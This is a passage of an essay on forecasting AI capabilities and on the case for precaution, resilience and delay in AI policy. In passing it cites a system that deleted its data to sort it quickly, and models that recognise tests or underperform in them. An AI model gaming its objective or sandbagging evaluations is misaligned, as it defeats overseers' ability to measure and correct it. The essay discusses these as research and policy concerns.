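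Ruan and colleagues also predicted GPT-4's performance as an agent, a system that carries out tasks over many actions, from models weaker than GPT-3.5. Unlike OpenAI's prediction, theirs required GPT-4 to exist already. OpenAI has not published the model's training computation, so the researchers had to place it by its scores on ordinary benchmarks. Their result helps a tester who has a finished model and wants to know how it will do on an expensive test. A developer who has not yet trained the model must also forecast its general ability, and the error in that forecast carries over into the predicted score.

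### Why many scores resisted

Research on multiple-choice exams, also from 2024, showed that a smooth score is not necessarily a predictable one. In *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) used five model families and twelve benchmarks to follow a score through each stage of its calculation. They started with the logarithm of the probability that a model gives to the correct answer out of everything it could write. On ARC Challenge, a school science test, this rose with computing power, with a correlation above 0.75, for about 90% of the questions. When they considered only the answers on offer and rescaled the probabilities to sum to one, that share dropped to 40%. Marking each answer right or wrong lowered it further.

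Accuracy on multiple-choice questions is hard to predict because it also depends on the probability that a model gives to wrong answers. Imagine a small model that puts 4% on the correct option and 3% on a tempting wrong one, and a larger model that puts 10% on the correct option and 12% on the wrong one. The larger model has a lower loss on the correct answer but gets the question wrong. A forecaster therefore has to predict how the probability of particular wrong answers will change, which ordinary scaling laws don't describe. The Brier score, a continuous measure that had made some of LaMDA's jumps disappear in 2023, did not restore the lost relationship between scale and performance. Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues thought that scaling laws for the wrong answers might be possible.

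Lourie and colleagues found that scores improved predictably on 18 of 46 tasks, or 39%. In the other 28, scores fell as models improved, rose and then fell, showed no trend, varied too much to fit, or stayed flat and then rose sharply. The choice of text for measuring loss could also reverse a comparison between sets of training data. On CoQA, a test of answering questions in conversation, one set looked better when they measured loss on web text, and a different set looked better when they measured it on computer code.

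Lourie and colleagues tested only whether one simple kind of curve fitted, so a task that fails their test may still follow some other pattern. Scores on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, showed no trend in one collection of models because those models covered too narrow a range of loss, but showed a trend in a collection with a wider range. Scores on CommonsenseQA went up and down in one group's experiments and followed a clean curve in another's, apparently because of details such as the number of answer options. Lourie and colleagues described the unreliability as a feature of current practice that better techniques might overcome.

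### The forecasts of 2026

Forecasting techniques have improved, including those for predicting loss. Several of the 2026 experiments use Delphi, a public series of models that researchers trained with one recipe at increasing scales so that others could practise forecasting. *Meta Models* (2026) used 81 Delphi runs of up to 3 × 10^20 operations to predict the loss of larger ones. Its method combines a Chinchilla-style formula with a general-purpose neural network that corrects the formula's errors. The average error over seven larger runs was 0.009, compared with 0.149 for the formula alone and 0.018 for the Delphi team's earlier forecast. The error grew as the predicted runs got larger, from 0.005 at 10^21 operations to 0.032 at 10^23, which is 333 times the largest run used for fitting.

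Language models can now make such forecasts too. In an example from *Reading the Tea Leaves, Again* (2026), Claude Opus 5 received the settings and early loss curve of a very small training run and predicted the rest of the curve with an average error of 0.045. All eight true values fell inside its 80% ranges. Given only the early curve, it had an average error of 0.58. One run with a single-layer model is weak evidence about large models, but it suggests that much of the information needed for a good forecast is in the training settings, which outsiders often don't know.

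Van Adrichem, Bailey and colleagues (2026), in *Hinted Scaling Laws*, address the hardest case for task scores, in which small models score close to zero and leave no trend to extrapolate. They make the test easier by a controlled amount. They show the model the first part of a correct solution, or the whole solution with some of its words hidden, or they let a stronger model that has seen the solution influence the choice of each word. In the 50-step example, a model with 0.90 accuracy per step almost never completes the task alone, but if it is given the first 40 steps, it has a 35% chance of completing the last ten, which is high enough for testers to measure easily.

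Van Adrichem and colleagues then fitted one formula to all the results:

accuracy = max(F, L + (A − L) · σ(β₁C + β₂H + β₃))

Here C is the logarithm of computing power and H is the amount of help. F is the floor score models get before they show any real ability, σ is the standard S-shaped curve, and L and A are its lower and upper limits. Because C and H appear in the same sum, an increase in H has the same effect as a proportional increase in C. Researchers can therefore use results from small models with a lot of help to forecast how large models will perform with none, by setting H to zero.

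On GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems, the Delphi model trained with 10^23 operations scored 25.9%. Van Adrichem and colleagues predicted this to within three percentage points from models trained with at most a thousandth of that computing power. An ordinary scaling law's prediction was 13 points too low, and still 12 points too low after they added models with up to a tenth of the computing power. They also tested several families of post-trained models on AIME, a mathematics competition, and Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. Across all these tests, their hinted forecasts had a median error of 4.3 points, compared with 21 for ordinary scaling laws. In one case, an ordinary law fitted to two small models predicted nearly 100% for a model that scored 12%, while the hinted forecast from the same two models was off by three points.

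This is the best evidence so far that an ability can look emergent and still be predictable, but it has limits that matter for planning. The main results leave out families in which every model scored zero, on the grounds that predicting zero is trivial. Since a forecaster does not know beforehand that the next model will fail, the main comparisons are little help in estimating how often the method would raise a false alarm. The Delphi target is also small, at a thousandth of the 10^26 operations that Anderljung and colleagues mentioned as a possible threshold for regulation. The method requires a known correct solution, and Van Adrichem and colleagues expect suitable problems to become harder to find as models improve. They have not yet tried the method on safety tests but think it worth doing, and they suggest that testers could give an agent the first part of a successful attempt and let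 it finish.

In *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics*, Patel, Reddy and colleagues (2026) also look for signs of ability in models that still fail. They run an expert's written solution through a model and record, at each word, how highly the model ranked the expert's choice and how certain its prediction was. A model that can't yet solve a problem may still rank the crucial steps highly. These measurements, taken during a training run, predicted later accuracy over an 18-fold increase in computing power with about half the error of other methods.

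The same measurements ranked 18 existing reasoning models on tasks that were not used to choose the measurements. The average rank correlation with the models' real performance was 0.81, compared with 0.36 for loss on ordinary web text, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. This is consistent with the claim in *Small-Scale Experiments* that equal loss means equal capability, because that claim applies only to models with the same pretraining data, and these 18 came from six families with different post-training. But it is evidence against using one loss figure to compare models from rival companies.

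The neural network of Hu and colleagues covers the widest range of tasks. Its error averages about two points but varies widely by task. It missed by half a point on HellaSwag, a test of everyday common sense, and by more than five on BoolQ. The network also held up better than simple S-shaped curves on unfamiliar models. The curves' errors were about four times as large on new model families and architectures as on new runs of familiar ones, which is a serious weakness in a planning tool because a company at the frontier is likely to be changing its designs.

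*Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (Zhang, Jin and colleagues, 2026) estimates the score a developer could reach after post-training with a given amount of pretraining computation. For each of six benchmarks, Zhang and colleagues drew a line meant to lie above 98% of models, then checked it against models released in the following months. On four benchmarks, the share of newer models below the line stayed within two percentage points of the target. Even an error that small can matter, because if only 96% of models fall below the line, twice as many as planned have exceeded it. Zhang and colleagues also compared old and new models only at levels of pretraining computation that both groups covered, so they tested forecasts for the next few months but not for larger models.

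On difficult mathematics, the estimated score of a near-best model with 13 billion parameters kept rising, from 3% at the start of the data to 94% at the end. On MMLU-Pro, a harder version of MMLU that depends more on knowledge than the mathematics does, it rose from 15% to 52%. Forecasters could not have predicted the rise in mathematics from scale alone. How much of such gains comes from reinforcement learning is a separate question.

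| Work | What it predicts | How far ahead | Error | Error of a simpler method |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Meta Models* | Loss | Up to 333 times the computing power | 0.009 on average, 0.032 at the far end | 0.149 on average |
| Van Adrichem and colleagues | GSM8K score | 1,000 times the computing power | Under 3 points | 13 points |
| Patel and colleagues | Accuracy later in training | 18 times the computing power | About half that of other methods | |
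| Hu and colleagues | Scores on 66 tasks | The last 80% of a training run | 2.0 points | 3.6 points |
| Zhang and colleagues | Line that 98% of post-trained models stay below | The next few months, with no increase in computing power | Share of models below the line off by 2.2 points | 3.6 points |

Earlier researchers sometimes mistook the results of careless or limited experiments for unpredictability. *Small-Scale Experiments* found that the scaling law for loss did not show up in small models when researchers tried only 4 or 16 combinations of training settings at each size, but was accurate when they tried 256. Van Adrichem and colleagues trained extra copies of the small Delphi models from different random starting points, which reduced their average forecasting error to 3.3 points, from 10.2 with a single copy at most sizes. Developers can afford this accuracy because small models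 cost little to train. But *Small-Scale Experiments* warns that extrapolation compounds small errors, so long forecasts remain risky even when the small-scale work is careful.

### What a planner can rely on

General ability can be forecast more reliably than anything except loss. Ruan and colleagues found that one factor explained most of the differences between models and rose steadily with computing power within each model family. Zhang and colleagues repeated the analysis with post-trained models. As in the earlier study, three factors explained nearly all of the variation (about 95%), but only the first rose clearly with pretraining computation. A planner can therefore expect a larger model to be better overall, and can estimate roughly by how much, without knowing whether it will be unusually good at programming or chemistry. That is enough to estimate a company's revenue, but safety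 depends more on a model's particular strengths, which are hard to predict from scale.

Forecasts of how well a model will do on a single task are worth acting on when small models already succeed sometimes, or succeed when given part of the solution. More of the tasks governments fear meet this condition than the phrase "unexpected capabilities" suggests. Experts know many of the steps in a cyberattack, or in a laboratory procedure that a novice might misuse, and could write them down. Evaluators could then measure how far small models get with partial help and estimate when a larger one would succeed alone. They would have to guard the written solutions closely, since anyone who stole them would no longer need the model. The premise that nobody can predict a model's capabilities is false for tasks like these.

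A median error of 4.3 points means that half of the forecasts were off by more than that, and a safety margin has to allow for those larger errors. Nobody yet knows how large they get at the frontier, because the public tests cover few model families and mostly small models. Delphi is the only one of the five families in the hinting experiments that researchers built for this purpose. For a task with many steps, planners should also expect a far wider error range for complete success than for each step.

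None of these methods helps with a task that has no known solution. The mathematical problems that OpenAI's models began solving in 2026 were open, so nobody could have shown a small model the first half of the proof. The same would be true of a new kind of attack. The methods also don't help with a task that nobody has thought to test, because they only predict scores on a given list of tests. Pachocki warned that companies may not be testing for the capabilities that come next, and more accurate forecasts for the existing tests would not add the missing ones.

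## The case that ignorance alone gives policy no direction

A third group of writers argues that governments can't choose a policy based only on the ignorance that even good forecasts leave. If nobody knows what a model will be able to do, nobody knows what people would lose by going without it.

### Risks on every side

The classic version of this argument comes from environmental law. In *Beyond the Precautionary Principle*, the legal scholar Sunstein (2003) compared official statements of the idea that regulators should act against a possible harm before anyone has proved it. The Rio Declaration of 1992 is a modest version, under which governments facing a threat of serious or irreversible damage may not cite a lack of full scientific certainty as a reason to postpone cost-effective measures. The United Nations' World Charter for Nature of 1982 goes further, suggesting that activities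 should not proceed when people do not fully understand their potential adverse effects. At a 1998 meeting at Wingspread in Wisconsin, a group of scientists, officials and activists put the burden of proof on whoever proposes an activity. Strong versions like these also drop Rio's restriction to serious or irreversible damage, as Sunstein had noted a year earlier in the Cato Institute's *Paralyzing Principle*.

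Sunstein objects to the strong principles because regulation creates risks too. Banning a pesticide or a drug exposes people to whatever the product would have prevented, while doing nothing exposes them to the product's risks. A rule against every unproven risk therefore forbids both courses and everything in between, so it "leads in no direction at all". Sunstein later restated the objection in *Au-delà du principe de précaution*, writing that such a principle "condemns the very steps that it requires".

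The 2023 pause letter is open to this objection. Its signatories wanted companies to be confident about the effects of a new system before training it, but nobody could be that confident about the effects of a six-month pause. A pause might give safety researchers time to catch up, or it might let a less careful developer take the lead. If the letter's standard applied to pausing as well as training, it would rule out both.

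A defender could require less than confidence and say that a government should choose the course whose outcomes are better understood. This rule would usually favor going without a new model, since the world without it is usually easier to predict. But the number of people who die of a common disease each year is well known, while the harm from a model that hasn't been trained yet is a guess. A government that followed the rule would therefore accept a large number of familiar deaths to avoid a smaller expected number of unfamiliar ones.

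None of this refutes the weak version of the argument for precaution, in which unpredictability matters because it makes severe harm more likely or harder to prevent. Sunstein agrees that regulators don't need certainty and that even a low risk may justify regulation. He compares such regulation to insurance, and thinks it sensible to spend heavily to guard against a small chance of disaster, as governments do with terrorism. He asks only that regulators use a "wide viewscreen", which means counting the risks their own measures create. Anderljung and colleagues could accept this condition and still want their licences and tests, if the benefits exceeded the costs.

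Sunstein also tries to explain why strong precautionary principles seem workable to so many people. People dislike losses more than they like equal gains, so a technology's possible harms weigh more with them than its possible benefits. They neglect probabilities when an outcome is frightening enough, and they worry most about dangers that come easily to mind. That last habit may work against caution about AI, because a catastrophe that has never happened doesn't come easily to mind. Even if Sunstein's explanation is correct, it doesn't show that a particular risk is small.

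### What delay would cost

The losses from delay are easy to overlook because nobody can point to the people who would have benefited. Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, mention self-driving cars, which face resistance even though they are safer than human drivers. In every month that this resistance keeps the cars off the road, some people are hurt in crashes that the cars would have avoided.

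Medicine could involve much larger numbers. Suppose a future model would find a drug that saves 10,000 lives a year. If a six-month pause in training delays the drug by six months, 5,000 people die whom it would have saved. The delay for patients could be shorter if the bottleneck is clinical trials, which take years, rather than drug discovery, a view that Kapoor and colleagues discuss. If laboratories already have more promising compounds than they can test, finding another compound six months later would cause few extra deaths, and speeding up trials would do more good than speeding up AI development. But if the model's drug is far better than the compounds awaiting trials and would go straight into trials itself, patients would get it six months later.

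Security is the other main example. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention?* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor discuss automated tools that find software flaws, such as fuzzers, which feed a program huge numbers of unusual inputs until something breaks. These tools have been "superhuman" for years, and anyone can download them. Attackers could use them, but defenders benefited more because they had deeper access to their own systems. A government that had kept such tools from the public as a precaution would have left everyone's software less secure.

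Narayanan and Kapoor also give a reason to think that a short delay might do less harm than these examples suggest. They expect the benefits of AI to arrive slowly, because firms have to build products and reorganise work, but they point out that an attacker doesn't have to wait for any of that. If reorganisation is what delays the benefits, releasing a model a few months later does little harm and postpones attacks that could otherwise start at once. A hospital can't repair all its software in a day, so it gains most if it can use a new model before attackers can. That favours early access for defenders over both an immediate public release and a halt in training. But this argument depends on knowing how attack and defence work, so a government ignorant of both couldn't use it to justify early access.

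### Estimates of catastrophe

Weighing these costs against the chance of a catastrophe requires an estimate of that chance. Narayanan and Kapoor (2024), in *AI existential risk probabilities are too unreliable to inform policy*, argue that no estimate is good enough to justify costly restrictions. Insurers can estimate the risk of a car accident from records of similar drivers, and astronomers can estimate the risk from large asteroids because they have seen thousands of small impacts and understand the physics. There is no comparable record of human extinction caused by AI, and no comparable theory of how AI will develop or how people will govern it. Forecasters therefore have to rely on personal judgement, and in a 2022 tournament run by the Forecasting Research Institute, they still disagreed after months of trying to persuade each other. The median AI expert put the chance of extinction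 from AI by 2100 at 3%, and the middle half of the experts ranged from 0.25% to 12%. The median among specialist forecasters was 0.38%, and a quarter of them gave figures close to zero.

A forecaster's track record doesn't help much with such rare events. Narayanan and Kapoor imagine two forecasters who know the true probability of everything they are asked about, with those probabilities spread evenly between zero and one. One reports each probability exactly. The other never goes below 1%, even for a one-in-a-million event. They disagree only about the rarest 1% of events, so under the common logarithmic scoring rule their average scores differ by less than one ten-thousandth. That gap is so small that showing with 95% confidence that the first is better would take around a hundred million forecasts, or around a trillion with the Brier score. Forecasters could therefore exaggerate the probability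 of rare catastrophes for their whole careers without anyone being able to prove it. The logarithmic rule encourages this, because it imposes an infinite penalty on anyone who assigns zero probability to an event that then happens.

Narayanan and Kapoor also make a political argument. Restrictions on AI, such as a ban on publishing a model's parameters, take something away from people who did nothing wrong. They think a liberal state should not limit freedom on the basis of "controversial beliefs that reasonable people can reject", so officials who restrict AI because of a probability must be able to justify it to the public. They do support policies that fit a wide range of risk estimates and would be worthwhile even if the risk were negligible.

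They accept other kinds of forecasts, including those of benchmark performance and economic effects. Someone could therefore agree with them and also be fully persuaded by the hinted forecasts of van Adrichem and colleagues. A good forecast of how well a model will write attack software leaves open how many people will use it and how much damage they will do.

In *Uncertainty, Catastrophic Risk, and AI Regulation*, the law professor Tokson (2024) replied that governments often regulate without precise probabilities, as they do for pandemics, climate change and genetic modification. He thinks the principle about controversial beliefs would invalidate many existing laws. He recommends maximin for a technology with a nontrivial chance of catastrophe, and he supported SB 1047, a California bill that would have imposed basic safety requirements on developers of frontier models. Tokson is right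 that governments can regulate under uncertainty, but Narayanan and Kapoor had not denied this. They objected to burdensome restrictions, and whether SB 1047 was one depends on the details of the bill.

Tokson also thinks the probability of extinction is easier to estimate than they allow. A forecaster can divide it into steps and multiply their probabilities. The steps might be whether someone builds AI more capable than humans, whether its goals diverge from human ones, and whether a displaced species then dies out. Each step has some precedent. One system trained to sort data quickly deleted it all because that was quickest, and humans have driven many less capable species to extinction. But if reasonable people place each of the three steps anywhere between 5% and 50%, the product ranges from about 0.01% to 12.5%, so the disagreement is as wide as before. Surveys don't resolve the disagreement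 either. Tokson cites one in which most AI experts put the probability of extinction at 10% or higher, more than three times the median for AI experts in the tournament.

The precedents make it hard to dismiss the risk as negligible, and that may be enough to justify inexpensive precautions. But it doesn't establish how much a government should spend or whom it should restrict. On this point, Narayanan and Kapoor's argument applies to the weak version as well as the strong one. If the chance of harm was already anywhere between one in ten thousand and one in eight, knowing that unpredictability raises it does little to help choose a policy.

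Their argument is about extinction, though, and most of the harms in Anderljung and colleagues' paper are smaller and less strange. Criminals attack computer networks every day, for example, so records of past attacks can be used to estimate what a more capable tool would add. An unreliable estimate can also be too low. A commenter on the pair's 2024 essay made this point, and asked why policies should have to be helpful if the risk is negligible but not if it is high. The commenter also questioned how the pair could be confident that restrictions on AI development would probably increase existential risk. One can know that a policy makes something more likely without knowing how likely it is, but that requires an argument, which they left for later.

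### Resilience and the events of 2026

Narayanan and Kapoor's alternative is resilience, the capacity of a system to withstand harm and adapt to it. Their essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), compares AI with electricity and the internet, which took decades to change the world. It makes resilience the general approach to catastrophic risk and treats reducing uncertainty as a policy goal in its own right. A summary of the essay, Austin ML Journal Club's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), lists measures that protect democratic institutions, measures that build the technical and policy capacity needed for defence, and measures that would help however AI develops. It also lists measures that assume AI will stay under human control, so part of the programme depends on a forecast about AI.

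In May 2026 the journalist Thompson (2026) challenged them on nearly this point in *The Big Question Lurking Beneath the AI Debate*. According to their reply, he agreed that AI would affect jobs slowly but pointed to growing risks in cybersecurity and biology. He thought AI was abnormal because some of its risks are emergent and unknown even to its developers, and that this justified "extraordinary" measures to keep dangerous products off the market.

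Narayanan and Kapoor answered that an intervention is extraordinary to the extent that it acts before harm has been demonstrated, restricts people who are not responsible for the harm, and bypasses the normal process of government. They didn't rule out precaution but said it needs a stronger justification, especially where a less restrictive alternative exists. They also doubted that restrictions would work, an argument that was missing in 2024. Controls on nuclear weapons depend on enriched uranium being hard to get, but the methods for building AI are well known, and publicly available models are at most a few months behind the best. To stop dangerous capabilities from spreading, a government would have to control the release of open models and perhaps license every new one. If someone then found a much cheaper way to train models, the controls would fail, and a society that had relied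 on them would be badly prepared.

Proponents of this view cite the history of encryption. The US government restricted exports of encryption software and wanted a way into private communications because it feared that criminals would communicate out of reach of the police. Courts and later administrations undid the restrictions, and encryption became the basis of online banking. The case is a good warning that restrictions can block benefits, but a poorer guide to unpredictability, because officials knew well what encryption could do.

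Narayanan and Kapoor propose that schools, hospitals and power grids get AI-assisted testing of their systems, and that more organisations pay people who report flaws. They also want suppliers of synthetic DNA to screen orders more carefully, and trusted experts to try making dangerous compounds with AI's help to find gaps in the defences. These measures would help whether or not an attacker used AI. They don't claim the transition will be painless. In the early years of the internet, 15-year-olds could bring down leading shopping sites, and Narayanan and Kapoor think government action could plausibly have reduced the damage. They also concede that limiting access to advanced models might help in the short run, and that testing before release could give defenders time to prepare. These concessions bring them closer to Anderljung and colleagues than the word "extraordinary" suggests, although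 the two sides still disagree about licences.

Resilience depends partly on prediction. A government can screen DNA orders because biologists know what someone making a pathogen would need to buy. Nobody can design a comparable check against a capability that nobody has imagined, so governments can only prepare in general ways, such as with competent agencies, spare capacity and good reporting of incidents. Resilience also works only if recovery is possible. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (2024) presents adaptation as a crucial complement to limits on what models can do, which is easier to defend than relying on either one alone. Resilience also takes competent government. Narayanan and Kapoor blame the neglect of resilience partly on the US federal government's weakness at ordinary policymaking, and warn that if policymakers don't invest in resilience, they may be forced into more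 onerous measures later.

Their view of AI became more conditional during 2026. In the 2025 essay they rejected "fast takeoff" scenarios and expected automation of AI research to increase gradually. In July 2026, Narayanan (2026) said in *What will be left for us to work on?* that their framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity occurred, for example through recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems automate AI research. That November, he and Kapoor joined Bommasani in founding a research organisation, STABL, whose first listed question is how to measure progress towards recursive self-improvement. Their early tests suggested that AI agents could not yet do open-ended research, because expert reviewers rejected the papers the agents wrote. They plan to repeat the tests with newer models. Kapoor and colleagues still want resilience to "become central", with alignment as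 one defence among several.

This is a reasonable way to respond to surprise, but it depends on the warning arriving early enough. Pachocki thinks AI research could advance suddenly as early as 2027. Hospitals and public agencies take years to improve their defences, so a test that detected the advance as it happened would come too late for most of them.

### Waiting for evidence

Other critics say governments should wait for better evidence. Michael Kratsios, the technology lead for Donald Trump's transition team in 2024, had earlier given cautious support to "narrowly tailored and evidence-based regulations" aimed at specific, identifiable risks. Read strictly, that standard excludes any rule meant to guard against unknown capabilities.

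One reply is that people can sometimes foresee a harm that has never happened. The Center for AI Policy's *Finding the Evidence for Evidence-Based AI Regulations* (2024) gives two examples. Geologists were reasonably confident in 1980 that Mount St. Helens would erupt, although it had been quiet for more than a century. Months before the attacks of 11 September 2001, the FBI had the information it needed to work out that terrorists were training for attacks with aircraft, although nobody had deliberately flown a plane into a skyscraper.

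These examples show that a harm without precedent is not necessarily too speculative to regulate. But they don't support acting on ignorance alone, because in both cases people had specific evidence of a specific danger. The geologists had measurements of a restless volcano, and the FBI had intelligence about particular people. The AI equivalent would be a test in which a model guides a novice through most of the steps to a biological weapon, and someone who holds the weak version would welcome that evidence. The examples are also chosen with hindsight. To know how far to trust such warnings, one would have to count the equally specific ones that came to nothing.

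The Center for AI Policy has a better answer to people who say nobody yet knows which safety rules to write. If information is lacking, governments can require companies to provide it, including what they spend on cybersecurity, how many chips they use for training and what serious incidents they have had. Anyone who sincerely wants policy to follow the evidence should find such a requirement hard to oppose.

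Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" between acting too early and waiting too long. Their framing is more even-handed than either side of this dispute, but it doesn't show which mistake is worse. That depends on whether a government could easily repeal a bad rule, and on whether the first conclusive evidence would be a worrying test result or the catastrophe itself. Narayanan and Kapoor concede at the start of their 2024 essay that by the time there is concrete evidence of an existential risk, "it may be too late".

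*A Moving Target*, by the policy writer Leicht, gives the most detailed account of what can go wrong with early rules. He wrote it in the summer of 2025, just after the US Senate voted 99 to 1 to drop a proposed moratorium on state AI laws. EU lawmakers first focused the AI Act on particular uses of AI. When general-purpose models became dominant, they added late provisions for those models, with thresholds based on training computation and duties for developers to meet before release. Both the thresholds and the pre-release duties became awkward when developers began to use far more computation while models answer and to update models continually. Leicht thinks SB 1047 would have had the same trouble with its thresholds.

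He doubts that governments can see such changes coming. The same chips serve many methods, so the purchase of a large cluster reveals little about how it will be used, and outsiders sometimes learn of a research breakthrough only when it is in a product. Effects on jobs or economic growth are easier to observe but may appear only after a sudden jump in capability. He concludes that nobody knows enough for comprehensive regulation, and admits that it may be too late by the time anyone does.

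The history of the AI Act supports both sides. The Act's first problem led Anderljung and colleagues to prefer rules for models over rules for particular uses. Their own remedy shares the second problem, because they also proposed a threshold based on training computation. But in Leicht's account, these mistakes led to onerous and confusing provisions that officials had to adjust through a code of practice. That harm is real, but it is far smaller than the harms that supporters of such laws want to prevent.

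Leicht's objection therefore applies to the weak version only when someone draws detailed, lasting rules from it. He opposed the moratorium himself, and he supports transparency requirements, whistleblower protection, outside evaluation and stronger state capacity, none of which depends much on how the technology develops. LawAI, a legal research group, similarly argues that governments should keep their options open. By 2026, in *Locked Down*, Leicht thought the threats were spreading from cybersecurity to biology and would eventually come from open models on ordinary computers, but he noted that many people found the likely government responses almost as appalling as the threats.

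### Who has to justify what

If a company guesses that its plan has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing catastrophe, critics of the strong version, such as Narayanan and Kapoor, would say that the guess has no authority. Defenders, who want extra caution because the company had to guess, would agree. The two sides disagree about who then bears the burden of proof. Narayanan and Kapoor place it on those who limit freedom, so they would leave the company free until somebody justified restricting it. The signatories of the pause letter would hold the company back until it justified its plan, because the plan imposes a risk on others.

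Ignorance gives no reason to prefer either allocation, since it is the same on both sides. A defender of the strong version has to argue for the second allocation on other grounds, such as that the people at risk never agreed to the risk or that some harms can't be undone. These grounds are serious, but they are strongest for catastrophes and weakest for ordinary products, so they still depend on some reason to think a catastrophe is possible.

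Supporters of the weak version can often avoid this dispute. The companies that added safeguards in 2025 were responding to a particular risk, because their tests could not rule out that the models would help with biological weapons. They still released the models, so most users lost little. A proposal to halt all training would need much more support, because the losses would be far larger and a test result about one danger would not show that every more capable model was too dangerous to build.

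## Whether uncertainty adds anything to expected harm

People who agree on who has to justify a risky plan still need a rule for judging the justification. The usual rule is to choose the option with the highest expected value, which is the sum of the values of its possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A 10% chance of losing 100 therefore counts as a loss of 10. Safety regulators often think in similar terms. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) defines risk as the combination of a harm's likelihood and severity. One of its examples is a US aviation standard, under which the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight should not exceed one in a billion per flight hour.

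Under this rule, uncertainty affects a decision only by changing the probabilities. Suppose a company thinks the chance of a catastrophe is either zero or two in a thousand, and that both are equally likely. It should act as it would if it had good reason to believe the chance was exactly one in a thousand.

The rule can still be cautious. Economists usually apply it to utility, a measure of how much outcomes matter to people, and a given loss matters more to people who have already lost a lot. Very large losses therefore get more weight than they would if the rule were applied to money. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Precautionary Principles* reports that, for this reason, some authors think precaution is already "built in" whenever probabilities are available.

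### When a wider error range means more danger

Suppose a developer's safeguards work for any model that scores up to 110 on some capability scale, and the developer's forecast errors follow a normal (bell-shaped) distribution. The table shows the chance that the model scores above 110 and the average number of points above 110, counting scores of 110 or less as zero.

| Forecast | Standard deviation | Chance of exceeding 110 | Average excess |
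|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5 | 2.3% | 0.04 |
| 100 | 10 | 15.9% | 0.8 |
| 115 | 5 | 84.1% | 5.4 |
| 115 | 10 | 69.1% | 7.0 |

With a forecast of 100, doubling the standard deviation makes the safeguards seven times as likely to fail. With a forecast of 115, the same doubling makes failure less likely, because the developer already expects the safeguards to fail and greater uncertainty gives them more chance of holding. If the forecast is exactly 110, the chance of failure is 50% whatever the standard deviation.

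So if every failure does the same damage, uncertainty favours caution only when the forecast is below the limit. But if the damage grows with each point above 110, uncertainty raises the expected damage even with a forecast of 115, since the average excess goes from 5.4 to 7.0. This happens because a model much stronger than forecast adds a lot of harm, while a much weaker one can only reduce the harm to zero.

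The same arithmetic applies to benefits. If any model scoring above 120 would find an important drug, then with a forecast of 100, doubling the standard deviation raises the chance of finding it from 0.003% to 2.3%. So under expected value, uncertainty is a reason for caution only when it adds more to the expected harm than to the expected benefit. That is plausible for a model whose ordinary commercial uses depend on its average performance and whose dangers begin at a high level of skill, but less plausible for one whose developers mainly hope for scientific breakthroughs.

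### What a delay can teach

These calculations assume the choice is between acting now and never acting. But a company or government can often wait, and waiting is worth more when there is more to learn. Arrow and Fisher's *Environmental Preservation, Uncertainty, and Irreversibility* (1974) introduced this idea into environmental economics, and the economist Claude Henry published a similar result the same year.

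Fisher (1997), in *Investment Under Uncertainty and Option Value in Environmental Economics*, restates it with the example of a piece of land. The owner can develop the land now or keep it as it is and decide later. Nobody can undo the development, and the owner will know more about its benefits by the time of the later decision. The option value of keeping the land is

E[max(P, D)] − max(E[P], E[D])

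P is the later benefit of preserving the land, D is the later benefit of having developed it, and E is the average over all the possibilities. The first term is the expected result for an owner who learns the truth and then picks the better use. The second is the expected result for an owner who must choose based on the averages. The first is never smaller than the second, so option value is never negative. This holds even if the owner doesn't dislike risk, as long as the owner learns something. Fisher notes that postponing the decision would gain nothing if no information about future returns arrived in the meantime.

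Suppose that releasing a model would bring a benefit of 15 but would also have a 10% chance of causing an irreversible harm of 100. Delaying the release for testing would mean a loss of 2.

| Choice | Calculation | Expected value |
|---|---|---|
| Release now | 15 − 0.1 × 100 | 5 |
| Wait for a perfect test, then release only if safe | 0.9 × 15 − 2 | 11.5 |
| Wait for a test that reveals nothing, then release | 5 − 2 | 3 |

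In all three cases, the company starts out equally uncertain and the possible harm is the same. Waiting is much better than releasing now if the test is perfect but worse if it is useless, so the case for delay depends on what the company will learn from the test.

*On option values in environmental and resource economics* (Traeger, 2014) explains the difference between two ways economists measure this advantage. Arrow and Fisher's measure is the value of learning, which is 8.5 in this example. The measure used for business investments is the net value of waiting, which is 6.5 after subtracting what the company pays for the delay. Using the 8.5 figure to argue for a pause leaves out that cost.

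Real tests catch only some dangerous models. If a test catches a share s of them and never raises a false alarm, waiting is worth 3 + 8.5s, which is better than releasing now once s is above about 24%. False alarms raise that threshold. If a test catches half of the dangerous models but also stops a fifth of the safe ones, waiting is worth only 4.55, and the company would do slightly better to release at once. Models that recognise tests or underperform in them reduce s, so a developer that expects this should spend the delay improving elicitation instead of running the same tests for longer.

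Even if we learn nothing during a delay, it can be worthwhile if it gives people time to prepare. If hospitals and software firms could use the time to cut the chance of harm from 10% to 5%, waiting would be worth 15 − 5 − 2 = 8. The same would be true of a danger that everyone understood perfectly, so this benefit doesn't depend on unpredictability.

The OECD names three requirements for option value: uncertainty, irreversibility and an opportunity to learn. AI developers are often uncertain, but whether the other two requirements are met depends on the decision. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers, but it can't recall published parameters or undo harm already done. Whether waiting helps a developer learn depends on where the information comes from. Fisher's landowner learns as time passes, but users make discoveries about a model only by using it, so developers may learn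 more by releasing it to a small group than by pausing.

The main objection is that waiting can be irreversible too. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of delaying emissions cuts, which adds greenhouse gases that stay in the atmosphere for a century or more. Delaying a drug can cause deaths, and a careful developer that waits may permanently lose its lead. Option value is a reason to choose the course that is easier to reverse, which will often be a short delay and seldom a permanent ban.

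There are also technical exceptions. *The Irreversibility Effect Revisited* reports that the tendency to avoid irreversible investments holds more widely than economists had recognised, but fails when people are very unwilling to move consumption from one period to another. Such people may not give up a benefit now to make a better choice later.

### Odds that nobody knows

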